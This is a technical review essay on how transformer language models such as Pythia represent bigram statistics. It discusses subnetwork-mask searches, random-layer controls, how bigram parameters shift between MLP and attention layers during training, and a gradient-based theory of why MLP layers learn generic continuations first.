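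Otsuka, Chijiwa and colleagues (2025), in *The Strong Lottery Ticket Hypothesis for Multi-Head Attention Mechanisms*, proved a version of this for attention. Two adjacent matrices, such as the query and key matrices, act together as a single matrix. Removing entries from two random matrices can make their product approximate any target of bounded size if the dimension between them is large enough. The theorem doesn't apply directly to Pythia, because it requires the width of a head to grow slightly faster than the width of its input, whereas a head in Pythia 70M is 64 wide and the residual stream is 512 wide. The extension to whole transformers also leaves out normalization. But the theorem still explains why a successful mask need not correspond to anything the model learned.

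Chang and Bergen tested this by running their search on networks with random parameters. The table gives the bigram correlations for all three models they used. "GPT-2 small (retrained)" is the GPT-2-style model with saved checkpoints that Chang, Tu and Bergen trained to study learning curves.

| Network | Pythia 160M | Pythia 1B | GPT-2 small (retrained) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained model, masked | 0.964 | 0.987 | 0.987 |
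| Entirely random model, masked | 0.787 | 0.896 | 0.759 |
| Random layers with trained embeddings, masked | 0.965 | 0.986 | 0.974 |
| Trained embeddings and no layers | 0.305 | 0.628 | 0.680 |
| Trained embeddings with a linear map between them | 0.615 | 0.936 | 0.921 |

In both Pythia models, random layers work as well as trained ones if the embeddings are trained. A high bigram correlation is therefore very weak evidence for a bigram mechanism in a model's layers. Even the entirely random version of Pythia 1B reaches a correlation of 0.896, far above the full trained model's 0.632. Chang and Bergen conclude that the search succeeds largely because the embeddings are trained.

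The last row supports the same conclusion. In Pythia 1B, a single matrix between the embedding and the unembedding gives a correlation of 0.936. This isn't fully independent evidence, because Chang and Bergen fitted the matrix to the outputs of the bigram subnetwork. The matrix also has about 4 million parameters, three times as many as the sparse subnetwork keeps. Still, the result shows that Pythia 1B's embeddings contain most of the information needed for bigram prediction in a form that a linear map can use.

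Other studies suggest that bigrams are especially easy to find with such a search. Cao, Sanh and Rush (2021), in *Low-Complexity Probing via Finding Subnetworks*, trained masks together with a small classifier to find subnetworks of BERT for three linguistic tasks. They then repeated the search with random layers, with and without the trained embeddings.

| Task | Trained BERT | Random layers, trained embeddings | Everything random |
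|---|---|---|---|
| Part-of-speech tagging | 93.4 | 87.5 | 71.5 |
| Named entity recognition | 87.9 | 68.1 | 30.8 |
| Dependency parsing | 86.9 | 54.3 | 39.8 |

Parts of speech depend mostly on the word itself, so trained embeddings help a lot in identifying them. The random network does badly at parsing, which depends on how words relate to each other. A bigram prediction depends only on the current token, so we should expect trained embeddings to help even more.

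Zhong and Andreas (2024), in *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers*, did roughly the opposite experiment, freezing the randomly initialized layers and training only the embeddings and unembeddings. These transformers achieved perfect accuracy on four algorithmic tasks, including ten-digit addition, and produced largely grammatical text. They were much worse at memorizing arbitrary answers to pairs of numbers, getting 4.5% right compared with 80.5% for a fully trained transformer. A token's embedding can store its bigram distribution, which depends on that token alone, but it can't simply store these answers, which depend on both numbers.

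Other interpretability methods have similar problems. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) found that trained and randomized transformers got similar scores on a standard measure of how well short descriptions fit a model's features.

The correlation of 0.986 for random layers doesn't show that random layers would also contain a good subnetwork of 1.4 million parameters, because all the searches in Chang and Bergen's table used λ = 0, which keeps about half of the parameters. Cao and colleagues measure the freedom of a mask by the number of bits needed to write it down, at one bit per maskable parameter. On this measure, an unrestricted mask for Pythia 1B contains 805 million bits, which leaves plenty of room to build a function from random parts. A mask that keeps only 0.17% of the parameters takes about 15 million bits to specify,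 because there are far fewer such masks. A search with λ = 100 on random layers with trained embeddings would be a much better test of whether training the layers matters.

Chang and Bergen recognize that their method may be too powerful a probe. They rely on the ablation, rotation and overlap results to argue that the subnetworks aren't arbitrary. I put the most weight on the ablation and overlap results.

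Together they show that the trained model depends on these parameters and that a search with a different target selects many of them too. Neither shows that the full model uses them to make bigram predictions, and Chang and Bergen don't claim that it makes such predictions at an intermediate stage. They say the subnetwork may not be unique or complete, since other parameters might be able to produce the same predictions.

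### Other places where models store bigrams

The direct path from the embedding to the unembedding is another possible location, but Elhage and colleagues expect it to hold only the bigram statistics that the rest of a full-sized model leaves out. Consistent with this, Chang and Bergen found that with all the layers masked out, the correlation is just 0.305 in Pythia 160M and 0.628 in Pythia 1B. The embeddings contain most of the information, but it has to be transformed before the unembedding matrix can use it.

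Chen, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Jet Expansions of Residual Computation*, looked for bigrams on the direct path and on paths that pass through one MLP layer and skip all the attention layers. For every token in the vocabulary, they calculated which next tokens each path would promote, without running the model on any text. In OLMo 7B, the path through the third MLP layer promotes the ending "-ing". In Llama 2 7B, the paths through MLP layers 6 and 18 both seem to promote it. When they ablated such layers, the scores of the relevant tokens fell. These paths are only part of the computation, because in the real model an MLP layer also receives what earlier layers have added to the residual stream.

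*Neurons in Large Language Models* (Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis, 2023) reports bigram-like behavior in individual neurons, the units between an MLP layer's two matrices. The study covered Meta's OPT models, which have 125 million to 66 billion parameters. A neuron in these models outputs exactly zero unless it is active, so it is easy to record what triggers it. Voita and colleagues called a neuron a token detector if one to five tokens accounted for at least 95% of its activations and it activated at least 95% of the time when one of those tokens occurred.

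The largest model has 5,351 of these detectors. One responds to forms of "weather" and promotes "patterns" and "conditions", while lowering the score of "weather" itself. More than 80% of the detectors push the stream away from the tokens that trigger them. Like the rotation in Chang and Bergen's study, this shifts the stream away from the current token and toward the next one, but here the shift happens over many layers. Each layer of the largest model detects at most about 1,500 tokens, but the layers together cover over 10,000 because each one mostly detects tokens that earlier layers don't.

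Voita and colleagues located these detector neurons in the lower half of the network, although Chang and Bergen describe them as spread across all layers and contrast this with the early change they found themselves. The two results therefore disagree less than Chang and Bergen suggest. The methods also measure different things. Voita and colleagues counted neurons devoted to a few tokens, which would miss a first layer that handles all tokens with overlapping groups of neurons. Chang and Bergen's search penalizes every parameter it keeps, so there is no benefit to including a detector in a later layer if the first MLP layer can already provide a similar prediction. Their subnetworks show where a compact bigram predictor can fit, but a trained model may well have bigram information in many other places.

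## How the bigram parameters are spread over layers as models train

The bigram subnetworks described so far came from fully trained models. To find out whether earlier versions of the models contain similar subnetworks in the same layers, Chang and Bergen repeated their search on 16 checkpoints each from Pythia 160M and Pythia 1B, and 21 from the retrained GPT-2 small. At each checkpoint they tried five values of λ, the weight of the penalty for keeping parameters, for a total of 265 searches. Each search took four to twelve hours on one graphics card, which may be why they sampled only a fraction of Pythia's 154 checkpoints.

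### Subnetworks keep improving after the bigram phase

Searches at different checkpoints produce subnetworks of different sizes, and larger ones usually have higher bigram correlations. To compare subnetworks at the same size, Chang and Bergen fitted a power-law curve for each checkpoint that relates the correlation to the number of parameters kept. They used the curves to estimate the correlation at 500,000, 1 million and 10 million parameters.

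In Pythia 1B, the correlation peaks at roughly step 4,000, about 3% of the way through training and more than 2,000 steps after the full model's outputs are most like a bigram model's. In the two smaller models, the subnetworks' correlation peaks more than 1,000 steps after the outputs begin to move away from bigram predictions. Chang and Bergen conclude that models continue to learn bigram distributions after this learning becomes less visible in their outputs.

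The delay is further evidence that training does not erase the bigram information. It is weaker evidence that the layers are still learning bigrams, because each subnetwork includes the embeddings from its own checkpoint, and better embeddings alone could raise the correlation.

After the peak, the same number of parameters gives a worse bigram predictor. In Pythia 1B, 500,000 parameters give an estimated correlation of 0.949 at step 4,000 but only 0.919 at step 143,000, so the share of variance left unexplained (one minus the squared correlation) rises from 10% to 16%. The paper doesn't report how many parameters the final model needs to reach 0.949. The final subnetwork with 1.38 million parameters has a correlation of 0.959, and interpolating between the two final values gives an estimate of about a million parameters, twice as many as at step 4,000.

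These estimates come from curves through only five searches each, and with 16 checkpoints the position of the peak is approximate. But the other two models show the same rise and decline, so the pattern is probably real.

Chang and Bergen suggest that later training partly "exapts" the bigram parameters. The term comes from evolutionary biology, where it describes a trait that takes on a new function. Parameters that first supported bigram predictions might come to support more precise ones, which would make the bigram information harder to extract.

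### The first MLP layer and attention's late growth

Chang and Bergen examined where the bigram parameters were in Pythia 1B, using the subnetworks found with λ = 100. At every checkpoint, the first MLP layer contained more of these parameters than any other layer. This was true even at step 0, when the model's parameters were still random.

The result at step 0 means that learning alone doesn't explain where the bigram parameters are. Chang and Bergen think this location may come from combining a transformer with a next-token loss, because training and the mask search both minimize that loss, and gradients may be larger in earlier layers.

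Changes between checkpoints are easier to interpret than the parameters' location at any one checkpoint, because the search procedure stays the same. Late in training, the subnetworks spread out more across layers, and more of their parameters are in attention layers. At Pythia 1B's last checkpoint, 82.1% of the subnetwork's parameters are in MLP layers and 17.9% are in attention layers. The attention share consists of 11.6% in the value-output matrices, which determine what a head copies, and 6.3% in the query-key matrices, which determine where it reads. Within each layer, these parameters are generally spread over all the heads, with no sign that a few heads specialize in bigrams.

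Attention's share of the bigram parameters grows late in training in both Pythia 160M and the retrained GPT-2 small. This growth therefore doesn't depend on whether attention can alter the first MLP layer's input, which it can in GPT-2 but not in Pythia.

### 17.9% is about half of an even share

The 17.9% should be compared with attention's share of the maskable parameters, which is one third in each block. If the residual stream has d numbers, the query, key, value and output matrices each have d² parameters across all heads, or 4d² in total. The MLP layer expands the vector to 4d numbers and returns it to d, using two matrices of 4d² parameters each, or 8d² in total. Attention therefore has 4d² of the block's 12d² maskable parameters.

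In Pythia 1B, d is 2,048 and there are 16 blocks. This gives 805,306,368 parameters, which matches the number that Chang and Bergen report as maskable. The final subnetwork keeps 1,378,087 of them. The shares in the table below are from the paper, but the counts and densities are calculated from those shares and do not appear in it.

| Part of the model | Maskable parameters | Share of maskable parameters | Share of final subnetwork | Parameters kept | Kept per 10,000 |
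|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP layers | 537 million | 66.7% | 82.1% | 1,131,000 | 21.1 |
| Value-output matrices | 134 million | 16.7% | 11.6% | 160,000 | 11.9 |
| Query-key matrices | 134 million | 16.7% | 6.3% | 87,000 | 6.5 |
| Whole model | 805 million | 100% | 100% | 1,378,000 | 17.1 |

Attention parameters are underrepresented in the subnetwork even at the end of training, when their share is highest. If the search had picked parameters at random, attention would have 33.3% of the subnetwork, but its actual share is 54% of that, or about 18%. Value-output parameters reach 70% of the share expected from random selection, and query-key parameters only 38%.

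### The share can rise whether MLP counts rise or fall

Chang and Bergen give percentages only for the last checkpoint and show the breakdown at earlier ones as proportions on a color scale. Proportions can't show whether the first MLP layer loses bigram parameters. The next table combines the late counts calculated above for Pythia 1B with invented early counts, chosen so that attention starts with a 10% share in every case.

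| What happens | Early MLP count | Early attention count | Late MLP count | Late attention count | Attention's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both counts rise | 900,000 | 100,000 | 1,131,000 | 247,000 | 10% → 17.9% |
| MLP falls, attention rises | 1,350,000 | 150,000 | 1,131,000 | 247,000 | 10% → 17.9% |
| MLP falls, attention stays the same | 2,223,000 | 247,000 | 1,131,000 | 247,000 | 10% → 17.9% |

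Only the second case looks like a move from MLP layers into attention. In the first, the subnetwork grows everywhere but faster in attention, and in the third, it doesn't change in attention.

The first case seems most likely, because the subnetworks need more parameters late in training. At step 4,000, a subnetwork with 500,000 parameters already reaches a correlation of 0.949, so adding more could raise it by at most 0.051. At the end of training, a subnetwork of that size reaches 0.919, while the best subnetwork of the final model reaches 0.987. Extra parameters can therefore improve the correlation more at the end of training, so a search with the same penalty will probably keep more of them. This evidence is indirect because the search minimizes cross-entropy rather than maximizing correlation. The actual parameter counts would settle the question.

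### Transfer, spreading or reuse

The simplest interpretation is that attention gradually takes over bigram prediction from the first MLP layer. Attention could, in principle, make most of these predictions. Each layer of Pythia 1B has eight heads, each 256 numbers wide. If all eight attend only to their own position, their value and output matrices together can apply any linear map to the 2,048 numbers in the residual stream. A single linear map between the model's trained embeddings already reaches a bigram correlation of 0.936.

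The results give no evidence, however, that bigram parameters move from MLP layers into attention. The first MLP layer still contains the most bigram parameters at the end of training, and MLP layers contain more than four times as many as attention. The subnetworks also become more spread out across layers in general, which a transfer from MLP to attention wouldn't explain. At most, the results are consistent with a partial transfer that was still at an early stage when training stopped.

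The evidence better fits spreading, in which the first MLP layer keeps its function while other layers, including attention layers, start to contribute. Chang and Bergen raise the possibility that value-output matrices store some of the bigram information, much as other researchers have found that attention parameters map a subject to its attributes. The theoretical analysis in *How Do Transformers Learn to Associate Tokens* (2026) also treats value matrices as a place where correlations between tokens can build up. Consistent with this, value-output matrices hold almost twice as many of the final subnetwork's parameters as query-key matrices do.

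Reuse, which Chang and Bergen call exaptation, would explain both the decline after step 4,000 and the growing share of attention. Suppose some neurons in the first MLP layer initially promote the tokens that often follow "to". Later, attention heads start to carry this layer's output to other positions, and training adjusts the same neurons so that their output is useful there too. A search for the parameters that produce bigram predictions would then have to keep extra ones elsewhere to cancel or correct what the neurons now add. Some of these extra parameters would be in attention layers, even though the bigram mechanism hadn't moved there.

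Under spreading, the parameters that made up the subnetwork at step 4,000 should still produce good bigram predictions at step 143,000, whereas under reuse they should do worse. Applying the mask from step 4,000 to the final model's parameters would be an easy test. A low bigram correlation wouldn't prove reuse, because all the weights and embeddings have changed after step 4,000, but a high one would be strong evidence against it.

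### Alignment with the rest of the model

Chang and Bergen also suggest that the subnetwork may need the attention parameters to match the full model's general patterns of activation. This could be because the later MLP layers and the normalization parameters were trained with a residual stream that always included attention's output. When a mask sets most attention parameters to zero, most of this output disappears, and the remaining layers receive input unlike any in training. A few attention parameters might restore roughly the right activations without containing any information about which token follows which.

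One could test this by replacing the output of the subnetwork's attention layers with its average over many tokens. This average doesn't depend on the current token, so it can supply a general offset but no bigram information. If the bigram correlation stayed high, attention would only be providing alignment, but if it fell, attention would be contributing something specific to each token.

Alignment could also explain why attention's share of the bigram subnetwork grows late in training. As attention layers contribute more to the full model, the MLP layers may come to depend more on their output. The growing share would then reflect a change in the whole model rather than anything specific to bigrams.

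### A fixed penalty on a less efficient subnetwork

The growth could also result from using the same λ at every checkpoint. With λ = 100 and 805 million maskable parameters, keeping a million parameters adds about 0.12 to the loss. The search keeps a parameter roughly when keeping it lowers the cross-entropy by more than its share of the penalty. If bigram predictions become harder to build late in training, more parameters meet this condition and the subnetwork grows.

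A larger subnetwork will probably have a larger share of attention parameters even if the model's organization hasn't changed. With λ at 0, the search keeps about half of all parameters. If it keeps about half of each matrix, attention's share is close to 33%. In the final Pythia 1B, attention's share is 17.9% at λ = 100, so it must then rise somewhere between these two settings as the subnetwork gets larger.

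Chang and Bergen say that their results are qualitatively similar for different values of λ as long as the subnetworks keep fewer than about 10% of parameters. This makes it unlikely that the trend appears at only one setting, but it doesn't answer this objection, because at any fixed λ the subnetwork could still grow between an early and a late checkpoint. The comparison needs subnetworks of the same size at each checkpoint. If attention's share still grows among subnetworks of, say, 1 million parameters, the fixed penalty isn't the cause.

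I think the simplest explanation is a combination of reuse and the fixed penalty. Reuse would make the subnetwork less efficient, the penalty would then let it grow, and the extra parameters would come from all over the model, including attention. This would also explain why the subnetwork becomes more spread out over layers. It doesn't fully explain why the subnetwork has so many more parameters in the value-output matrices than in the query-key matrices, since parameters picked evenly from all over the model would include equal numbers of both.

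### Embeddings that change during training

The search never masks the embedding and unembedding matrices, but training changes them, so the task for the layers between them is slightly different at each checkpoint.

In *Learning to Read Out*, He, Shen and colleagues (2026) tracked the unembedding matrices of Pythia 160M, 1B and 6.9B across 32 checkpoints. They described each token's row as a combination of a few directions from a shared set, and measured how these directions changed in strength and orientation. In all three models, the changes were most concentrated between steps 512 and 1,600. Around this time, it also became possible in Pythia 160M to tell from a token's row whether the token belonged to a broad word category, such as nouns for animals.

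Changing embeddings are therefore a plausible reason for the subnetwork's improvement up to step 4,000. Early in training, Pythia 1B's unembedding matrix also lags behind its layers. When He and colleagues decoded the final activations from step 256 with the unembedding matrix from step 1,000, the loss on Wikipedia text fell by 1.50 nats (units of surprisal based on the natural logarithm). At step 512, the same swap lowered the loss by only 0.15 nats.

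Most of this reorganization is over before the subnetwork peaks, so it can't easily explain the decline or attention's late growth. But the unembedding matrix keeps changing after step 1,600, and some directions in Pythia 160M and 1B emerge only late in training.

*Vocabulary embeddings organize linguistic structure early in language model training* (Papadimitriou and Prince, 2025) found more evidence of late changes. It compared the distances between words in the embeddings of Pythia 12B and OLMo 7B with human similarity ratings and with grammatical categories. The match peaked at around 15% of training. The embeddings kept changing quickly after that, and the input and output embeddings became less correlated. If the same happens in Pythia 1B, its layers have to make up for a growing difference between the input and output embeddings, which could take more parameters.

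This explanation is weakened by Papadimitriou and Prince's finding that the embeddings of frequent words settle early. They also found that the words that change most in the last 85% of training are rare, often technical words, which move closer to their own inflected forms. Chang and Bergen measure the bigram correlation over tokens of ordinary web text, most of which are frequent words, so late changes to rare words should have little effect on it.

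A direct test would repeat the search at every checkpoint with embeddings from a single checkpoint. Chang and Bergen did something similar when they combined trained embeddings with random layers. The results would need careful interpretation because layers and embeddings adapt to each other's coordinates. For example, He and colleagues used Pythia 1B's activations at step 1,000 to choose between verb forms such as "is" and "are". Accuracy was 80.0% with the unembedding matrix from that step and 92.5% with the final one. When they rotated the final matrix to match the step-1,000 matrix as closely as possible, accuracy fell to 56.6%.

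Another option is to change how fast the embeddings learn. He et al. trained 31-million-parameter models that differed only in the learning rate of the unembedding matrix. Each fourfold increase in that rate halved the step at which the matrix's directions typically reached their greatest strength, from 128 to 64 to 32, with little effect on the final loss. If attention's share of the bigram subnetwork also grew earlier in models whose unembedding matrix learned faster, the embeddings would be at least partly responsible. However, these models were trained on only 10 billion tokens and would need longer training to show a late trend.

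### Measurements that would separate the explanations

Three further measurements at each checkpoint would narrow down the explanations. The first is a count of the bigram parameters in each layer and type of matrix, for subnetworks with the same bigram correlation. The second is a search for subnetworks that keeps parameters only in MLP layers, or only in attention layers. The third is an ablation that sets the subnetwork's MLP parameters, its attention parameters, or both to zero in the full model. The table lists what each explanation predicts as training continues.

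| Explanation | Counts at equal correlation | Masks limited to one layer type | Ablation by layer type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer | MLP count falls, attention count rises | MLP-only masks get worse, attention-only masks get better | MLP parameters matter less, attention parameters matter more |
| Spreading | MLP count stays about the same, attention count rises | MLP-only masks stay good, attention-only masks get better | Attention parameters start to matter, MLP parameters still do |
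| Reuse | Both counts rise | MLP-only masks need more parameters | Removing MLP parameters increasingly damages predictions that use earlier tokens |
| Alignment | Attention count rises more than MLP count | MLP-only masks get worse, attention-only masks stay poor | Removing attention parameters does damage, but average outputs repair most of it |

The limited masks need a control with random layers, because a search can also build bigram predictions out of random layers. The useful measure is how much better trained MLP layers predict bigrams than random ones with the same number of parameters.

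Ablation in the full model damages far more than bigram predictions, so it also helps to remove only the subnetwork's attention parameters and measure the bigram correlation of what remains. If the final Pythia 1B subnetwork still had a correlation of about 0.95 without its 247,000 attention parameters, their growing share would matter little to its bigram predictions.

*Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) followed attention heads in Pythia 14M that help to represent ambiguous words. At step 2,000, removing two heads in layer 3 together did much more damage to the layer's representations than removing either one alone, which suggests that each could partly make up for the loss of the other. By the last checkpoints, the function had become concentrated in one head instead of spreading, and removing that head alone did nearly as much damage as removing both. It is therefore important to remove components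 both separately and together, since removing heads only one at a time could have missed how important the pair was at step 2,000.

Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) combined neuron counts with causal tests in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, which studies how Pythia models choose between "is" and "are" after phrases such as "The keys to the cabinet". At each checkpoint, they ranked MLP neurons by their estimated effect on this choice and looked for the smallest group at the subject's position that was at least 50% necessary and 50% sufficient. To measure necessity, they set the neurons to their average values and checked how much of the preference for the correct verb disappeared. To measure sufficiency, they gave the neurons the values they have in a matching sentence whose subject is singular instead of plural, or the reverse, and checked how far the preference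 shifted.

In Pythia 1B, this group had 42 neurons at step 8,000, 21 at step 18,000 and 41 at step 50,000. All 21 neurons from step 18,000 were already in the group at step 8,000, 20 were still in it at step 50,000, and 18 at the end of training. The circuit changed size but kept its core, which percentages per layer could not show. Comparing individual parameters in the same way would show whether the bigram subnetworks at steps 4,000 and 143,000 share a core in the first MLP layer.

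### No published replication so far

Chang and Bergen presented their work at NeurIPS 2025, and no one appears to have published a replication of the checkpoint experiment since. Michaelov and colleagues cite it as concurrent evidence that language models calculate n-gram probabilities, but they studied outputs and didn't search for subnetworks. The evidence that attention's share grows late in training therefore comes from one research group, using one search method on three models, the largest with about a billion parameters.

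Some of the missing measurements would take little work. Chang and Bergen, in *bigram-subnetworks-pythia-160m*, provide the mask for the fully trained Pythia 160M, with a 1 or 0 for every parameter under its original name. Anyone can use it to count the bigram parameters in each matrix, or to remove the attention parameters and test what is left. The mask covers only the end of training, so studying the change over time would mean running the searches again on earlier checkpoints. In Pythia 1B, it would be best to avoid step 116,000. *Measuring Structured Predictability in Neural Training Dynamics* (2026) reports that the published parameters for that step seem to come from a different training run.

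## Why MLP layers learn word pairs before attention does

Chang and Bergen's searches place most bigram parameters in the first MLP layer even in an untrained model, so they can't explain what training does. Chen, Bruna and Bietti instead calculated the gradients in a model small enough to analyze exactly. They presented the experiments in *How Truncating Weights Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2024) and extended the theory in *Distributional Associations vs In-Context Reasoning* (2025). Their results give a reason for MLP layers to learn a generic continuation before attention does, but it applies to single-token frequencies at least as well as to word pairs.

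### A task with one generic answer and many specific ones

After "John gave a book to", the word "the" is a reasonable guess whatever came before. If Mary appeared earlier in the text, "Mary" may be a better one. Chen and colleagues reproduced this choice with artificial tokens. Their vocabulary has 65 ordinary tokens and one generic token, which plays the part of "the". One of the ordinary tokens is the trigger, which plays the part of "to". They generate each sequence as follows:

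1. Pick a target at random from the ordinary tokens. It plays the part of "Mary" and stays the same throughout the sequence.
2. Generate the tokens one at a time. After the trigger, the next token is the generic token with probability α and the target with probability 1 − α. After any other token, the next one follows the character-pair frequencies in a small Shakespeare corpus.
3. End the sequence with the trigger, and have the model predict what comes next.

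The generic token is correct with probability α in every sequence, so a model can learn to predict it without using the context. To predict the target, the model has to find an earlier trigger and copy the token after it, as an induction head does.

The researchers trained a two-layer transformer on this task with α = 0.5. Within about five steps, it gave the generic token a probability close to 1. This probability then fell to about 0.5 as the model learned to find the target. On test sequences where the target always follows the trigger, the trained model still gave the generic token a probability of about 0.5. Removing the second MLP layer raised the target's probability to about 0.98. The attention layers can therefore find the target without that layer, which mostly supplies the generic answer.

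Removing the first MLP layer had the opposite effect: the model predicted the generic token with high probability. But which MLP layer matters depends on the model's design. In a variant whose second MLP layer was a linear map, removing the first MLP layer helped more than removing the second. The experiment is good evidence for a division between MLP layers and attention, but it doesn't explain why Chang and Bergen found most bigram parameters in the first MLP layer of much deeper models.

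### The first gradient step

For the theory, Chen and colleagues used an even simpler model, with one attention layer and one feed-forward matrix running in parallel, as in a Pythia block. The token embeddings are fixed and at right angles to each other, so tokens don't interfere. All trainable weights start at zero, so the model initially gives each of the N + 1 tokens probability 1/(N + 1).

Theorem 1 describes the margin after one step of gradient descent, meaning the generic token's score minus the highest score of any other token. The step raises a token's score in proportion to how often that token was correct, minus the probability the model gave it. The feed-forward matrix always receives the trigger as its input, so it raises the generic token's score by η_f(α − 1/(N + 1)), where η_f is its learning rate. Each ordinary token is correct with probability (1 − α)/N, so its score changes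 by η_f((1 − α)/N − 1/(N + 1)). The difference is

MLP margin = η_f(α − (1 − α)/N) ≈ η_f α

Attention starts with a much less useful input. Its query-key parameters are zero, so it spreads its weight evenly over the whole sequence. They also receive no gradient at first, because where a head reads makes no difference while its value matrix is zero. The value matrix receives an average of all the tokens in the sequence, in which each type of token has a share of only about 1/N. It therefore links the generic token to every type of token, with a strength of about α/N each. When the model averages over a new sequence, these weak links again produce a total of about α/N, so

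attention margin ≈ η_v α/N

where η_v is the value matrix's learning rate. With N = 65, α = 0.5 and both learning rates set to 1, the MLP margin is about 0.5 (0.492 before rounding) and the attention margin is about 0.0077. The MLP margin is roughly 65 times as large, and a larger vocabulary would widen the gap.

A margin of 0.5 only raises the probability of the generic token from 1.5% to 2.5%. The model needs a margin of ln 65, or about 4.2, to reach the correct rate of 50%. The researchers approximate later steps by adding η_f(α − p) to the margin at each step, where p is the current probability of the generic token. Under this approximation, the feed-forward matrix alone brings the probability to about 37% in ten steps, while attention adds less than 0.08 to the margin.

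The theorem also covers random variation between training sequences. The feed-forward matrix receives the same input every time, so it needs very few sequences, and that number grows only with the logarithm of N. Attention's input varies from sequence to sequence and its signal is weak, so the number of sequences it needs grows in proportion to N. The value matrix could learn the generic token as quickly and reliably as the feed-forward matrix if it had enough sequences and a learning rate about N times higher.

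### How far the theorem applies to word pairs in Pythia

Some of the MLP layers' advantage depends on the optimizer. Chen and colleagues trained their main models with plain gradient descent, in which a gradient 65 times smaller gives an update 65 times smaller. EleutherAI trained Pythia with Adam, which rescales each parameter's updates by the recent size of its gradients. This rescaling would remove much of the difference in speed, but attention's signal would still be noisier.

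Chen and colleagues used Adam for a harder version of the task, in which the model also has to count how often two candidate tokens follow the trigger. Truncating the last MLP layer improved the three- and four-layer models, while the five-layer model failed to converge. This suggests that the generic answer also ends up in MLP layers under Adam, but it doesn't show which layers learn it first.

A more serious limitation is that every prediction in training comes right after the trigger, so the model can do equally well by promoting the generic token everywhere, without learning to associate it with the trigger in particular. In the trained two-layer model, the second MLP layer promotes the generic token for every input token. Theorem 1 is therefore at least as much about learning how common a token is as about learning which tokens follow each other.

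Another experiment is closer to real bigrams. They trained models for 100 steps to predict character pairs, keeping the total number of parameters fixed but varying the split between MLP and attention layers. Models with fewer MLP parameters had a higher loss. The reasoning behind Theorem 1 also partly carries over. Before an attention head has learned which tokens to attend to, the current token is a small part of its input, whereas the first MLP layer in Pythia receives that token without others mixed in.

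Models without attention layers also learn bigram predictions before longer patterns, so the theorem isn't needed to explain that order. It is more useful for explaining where a transformer stores the early statistics than why it learns them early.

### Why attention turns to the target

Theorem 2 covers training from the point where the feed-forward matrix already predicts the generic token at the correct rate. The errors on that token average to zero, so it provides almost no further gradient. The remaining error is about which of the 65 ordinary tokens is the target, and attention learns to reduce it in two stages.

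The value matrix changes first. Because the target token repeatedly follows the trigger, it appears in the sequence more often than it otherwise would. A token's presence is therefore weak evidence that it is the target, so the value matrix learns to raise the score of whatever token the head attends to.

Once the head copies tokens, where it attends affects the loss, so the query-key parameters start to receive a gradient. This gradient increases attention to positions just after a trigger. Among those positions, it favors the target over the generic token, because copying the generic token would not reduce the remaining error. Both effects are tiny after one step. The preference for positions after a trigger is at least of order 1/N³, and the preference for the target over the generic token is at least of order 1/N⁴.

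Chen and colleagues observed the same preference in their two-layer model. They first trained it without the generic token, and its second attention layer learned to attend to every position after a trigger. When they added the generic token and continued training, attention shifted to the positions that contained the target.

In this account, attention learns to predict what the MLP layer can't, and never takes over the generic prediction. Any growth in attention's role would then come from new functions, not from functions moving out of the MLP layer. The account fits early training, but it doesn't predict Chang and Bergen's finding that attention's share of the bigram parameters grows late in training.

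The theorem also assumes unlimited data and an α of at most about 0.38, although the main experiments used 0.5. In a related derivation of why attention avoids the generic token, Chen and colleagues found that the result depends on this token being rarer in the sequences than the others, and would reverse if it were more common. This matters for language models because "the" is one of the most common tokens in English.

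### "The" and the correct name in Pythia 1B

To see whether a real language model shows the same order, Chen and colleagues tracked Pythia 1B's predictions through pretraining. They used 100 sentences like "When Mary and John went to a store, John gave a drink to", with random names. They wrote "a store" instead of "the store" so that the model couldn't copy "the" from the context.

From about step 10 to step 1,000, the model consistently predicted "the" and gave the two names nearly equal probabilities. The probability of the correct name started to grow after step 500, and after about step 2,000 it was higher than that of both "the" and the other name. The prompt "Madrid is located in" gave a similar result, with "the" rising early and "Spain" later.

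The early rise of "the" doesn't show that Pythia had learned the pair "to the", because a model that has learned only single-token frequencies predicts a very common token after every word. Output statistics suggest that Pythia was mostly learning these frequencies at this point. In a further test with 30 prepositions and 40 sentence beginnings that end in one, "the" became a top prediction of three Pythia models at around step 10. This test doesn't separate the two explanations either, because "the" is likely after all of these inputs. A useful control would be words that "the" rarely follows, such as "a" or "very". If the model had learned word pairs, "the" should be less probable after these words than after prepositions.

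The later rise of the correct name is stronger evidence, since word frequencies and bigrams can't determine which of the two names is correct. It shows that a context-dependent prediction appeared more than a thousand steps after the generic one, but not which layers produced either.

### Weakening the generic answer with LASER

To connect the generic answer to particular layers, Chen and colleagues used LASER (layer-selective rank reduction), a method introduced by Sharma, Ash and Misra (2023), in *The Truth is in There*. It relies on singular value decomposition, which rewrites any matrix as a sum of simple terms:

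W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each term responds to one direction in the input, v, and writes one direction in the output, u. The singular value σ gives its strength, and the terms run from strongest to weakest. LASER keeps the strongest terms of one chosen matrix and deletes the rest, without retraining. When Sharma and colleagues applied it to an MLP matrix in GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, accuracy on a set of factual questions rose from 13.1% to 24.0%. Before the change, the model had often answered the questions it now got right with a common word such as "the" or "of".

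For each task, Chen and colleagues searched for the layer, matrix and number of terms that worked best. For the name task in Pythia 1B, they truncated the input matrix of the 11th of 16 MLP layers to 16 of its 2,048 terms (0.8%). For "Madrid is located in", they truncated the input matrix of the last MLP layer to 25 terms (1.25%). The table shows the probability of the correct answer divided by the probability of "the" at step 14,000.

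| Task | Ratio in the full model | Ratio after LASER |
|---|---|---|
| Correct name against "the" | 2.3 | 12.3 |
| "Spain" against "the" | 0.16 | 11.3 |

After truncation, Pythia 1B completes the second prompt with "Spain" instead of "the north of Spain". The model can produce the correct answers without the deleted terms, so the mechanism behind those answers does not rely on the part of the generic mechanism that LASER removes. To that extent, the generic and specific answers compete in the final scores, as they do in the artificial task.

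But LASER only shows where a researcher can weaken the generic answer once the model also has a good alternative. Its benefit for the name task appears after step 2,000, long after "the" became dominant. The truncated layers are also far from the first MLP layer. By the 11th layer, attention has added a lot of context to the residual stream, so the deleted terms may respond to the whole phrase rather than just to "to" or "in".

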